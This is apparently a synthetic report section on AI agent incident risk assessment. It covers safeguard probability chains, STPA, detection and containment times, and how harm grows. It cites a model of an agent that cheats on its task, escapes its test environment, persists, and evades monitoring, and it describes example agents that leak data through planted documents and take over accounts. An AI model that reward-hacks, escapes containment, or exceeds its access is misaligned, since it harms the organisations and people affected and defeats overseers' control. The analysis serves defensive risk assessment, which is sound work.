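This method can account for safeguards because each one lowers the chance that the chain continues. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance in a given year that an attacker gets such a document into the store, a 40 per cent chance that the agent then follows it, and a 5 per cent chance that a filter on outgoing messages misses the data. The chance of a leak that year is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. A filter with a 1 per cent chance of missing the data would lower it to 0.2 per cent.

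The response to an incident is harder to include in a risk assessment. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) presents a risk model of the Hugging Face attack that counts an incident only if five events all happen: the agent cheats on its task, escapes its test environment, gains usable access and persists, and the monitoring fails to stop it before it affects anything outside. Multiplying the probabilities of these events can estimate how often agents cause incidents, but the model counts an attack that somebody stops after an hour the same as one that lasts a month.

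An assessor can correct this by adding branches for different detection times. Suppose the agent in the first example leaks 100 records an hour until somebody notices.

| Time to detection | Chance | Records leaked | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| 1 day | 30% | 2,400 | 720 |
| 30 days | 10% | 72,000 | 7,200 |

The average leak is 7,980 records, and 90 per cent of that average comes from the branch where detection is slowest. If the company could detect those leaks within a day as well, the average would fall to 1,020.

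STPA starts from the loss and works back to the people and programs that should prevent it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an agent that works on an AI company's confidential code. The analyst first defines the loss (stolen intellectual property) and the hazard (the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders). The analyst then maps who controls what and what information they receive, and asks how each command could be unsafe. For example, a team that can shut down the agent might fail to do so, shut it down when nothing has leaked, act too late, or keep it off for too long. Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of these failures.

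Carlucci and colleagues give two possible causes of a late shutdown, neither of which involves a broken part. The person who sees the problem may have to wait for approval, or the alert may be stuck in a queue.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers slow responses and unnecessary shutdowns from the start, but it gives no probabilities, so a company cannot use it to decide whether to spend its next $100,000 on a better filter or on faster approval. The results also depend on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards they found because they lacked data from inside a company.

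Mylius cites some evidence that STPA finds real problems. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, but the judgement relies on hindsight and concerns ordinary software reliability.

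Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to examine how safeguards can weaken together. The same policies often govern the agents, the people who review their code and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, a company may allow more exceptions, drop alerts that rarely reveal a problem, and keep the same number of reviewers while agents write more code. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but together they weaken several safeguards. A new model can have a similar effect overnight if the company set up its monitoring for the previous one. Carlucci and colleagues inferred these patterns from public documents and have not confirmed that they occur.

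The methods work best together. Analysts can use STPA to identify delays and shared weaknesses that a probabilistic assessment would otherwise leave out, then use the probabilistic assessment to estimate which fixes to fund first.

### What a slow response costs

The damage from a slow response depends on how the harm grows. Suppose an agent breaks into a network and the harm doubles every 6 hours until somebody contains it. After t hours,

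harm = initial harm × 2^(t/6)

If a trigger ten times larger does ten times the initial harm, the final harm is also ten times greater. Every six hours of delay in the response doubles the final harm, so a delay of about 20 hours (6 × log2(10) ≈ 19.9) has the same effect as a trigger ten times larger.

If harm grows in proportion to time, as when a faulty program wrongly charges the same number of customers every day, taking ten times as long to respond does as much damage as a trigger ten times as severe. That would mean taking 20 hours for a company that usually responds in 2 hours, and 20 days for one that usually responds in 2 days. If all the harm is immediate, as when an agent makes a single irreversible payment, response speed doesn't affect it.

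| How harm grows | Delay that matches a tenfold trigger |
|---|---|
| Doubles every hour | 3.3 hours |
| Doubles every 6 hours | 20 hours |
| Doubles every day | 3.3 days |
| In proportion to time | Ten times the usual response time |
| All at once | None |

An agent that starts with one computer and doubles the number it controls every 6 hours will control a network of 1,000 after about 60 hours. It then has no more computers to take over, so further delay in containing it adds no damage of this kind. A trigger can also be more severe because it spreads faster. If containment takes 24 hours, harm grows 16-fold when it doubles every 6 hours and 256-fold when it doubles every 3 hours.

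Real computer attacks vary just as much in speed. Ransomware can encrypt a victim's files in under five minutes, while other attacks spread through a network for days, according to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026). The paper also reports that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time, which is another reason to let the person on duty order a shutdown.

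A faster response can also do harm. *OpenSec* (2026) tested how AI models responded to simulated attacks. GPT-5.2 acted the soonest, after investigating for 27 per cent of the episode on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70 per cent and had the lowest rate of false positives, though even that was 45 per cent. Such mistakes are harmful if the response disconnects a hospital or a power station. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore recommends preparing society for harm from both emergency shutdowns and AI systems. But waiting is also risky in critical infrastructure, because a late or badly coordinated response can let a cascade continue, as *SoK* (2026) notes.

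### What an assessor should record and vary

An assessor can compare the effects of trigger severity and institutional preparedness by estimating the harm from one event and then changing each factor in turn. Suppose an agent takes over 10 of a company's 10,000 accounts, and the number it controls doubles every 6 hours. Staff detect the attack after 12 hours and contain it 6 hours later, when the agent controls 80 accounts.

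| Change | Accounts taken over |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Agent starts with 100 accounts | 800 |
| Detection takes 36 hours | 1,280 |
| Containment takes 12 hours | 160 |
| Agent can reach only 50 accounts | 50 |
| Agent starts with 100 accounts and detection takes 36 hours | 10,000 |

An extra hour increases the harm by the same amount whether it is added to detection or containment. Detection seems to matter most only because the table adds 24 hours to it and 6 to containment. The assessor should therefore base the ranges on evidence, such as times from drills and past incidents. In the 2026 cases, developers took between nine days and several months to detect what their agents had done, so an assessor who varied detection time only between 12 and 36 hours could greatly understate its importance. The assessor should also change factors together. In the last row, two changes combined let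 the agent take over every account, although neither alone gives it more than 13 per cent of them.

Dependence between safeguards affects how often such an event happens. In the earlier example of three safeguards, a common cause raised the share of events that get through from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. If each successful attack leads to the loss of 80 accounts, the average loss per attempt rises from 0.08 accounts to about 4. This is a larger proportional change than any single change in the table.

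A useful assessment would therefore record at least five quantities.

| Quantity | What to record | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger size | Number of agents, their permissions, how fast harm grows | A tenfold larger start, faster growth |
| Exposure | People, accounts and systems within reach | Wider deployment, broader access |
| Time to detection | From the start of the event until somebody recognises it | Nights and weekends, a missed alert |
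| Time to containment | From recognition until the last agent stops | An absent manager, a supplier who does not answer |
| Dependence between safeguards | Shared software, suppliers, policies and staff | Failure of everything that shares one of them |

Risk assessments should treat time to detection and time to containment separately because they have different remedies. Better monitoring speeds up detection, while practice and the authority to act speed up containment. *AIR* (2026), which proposes an incident response system for agents, also measures how long the system takes to create a rule to prevent a repeat of the incident.

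Carlucci and colleagues recommend regularly reporting the time from alert to intervention, the share of activity that a company monitors, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Under their proposal, auditors would get the full data and the public would get only summaries, since the details could help an attacker. Companies already have much of this information or could collect it cheaply.

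### How far anyone has tested resilience

Response times are the hardest part of such an assessment to estimate for society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues describe efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Like Mengesha, they argue that organisations invest too little in resilience because others share the benefits.

Their report appeared in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. Incidents since then have tested how some AI companies and victims detect and contain agents, but not how hospitals, power companies or local governments would cope with an AI failure that did serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists incident response and resilience as subjects for research and notes that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts near-miss reporting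 and joint international exercises as measures of readiness.

An untested measure may work better or worse than its designers expect, so an assessor should use a wide range of response times. If a release looks acceptable when detection takes 12 hours but not when it takes 36, the developer and its customers should run a drill before they decide.
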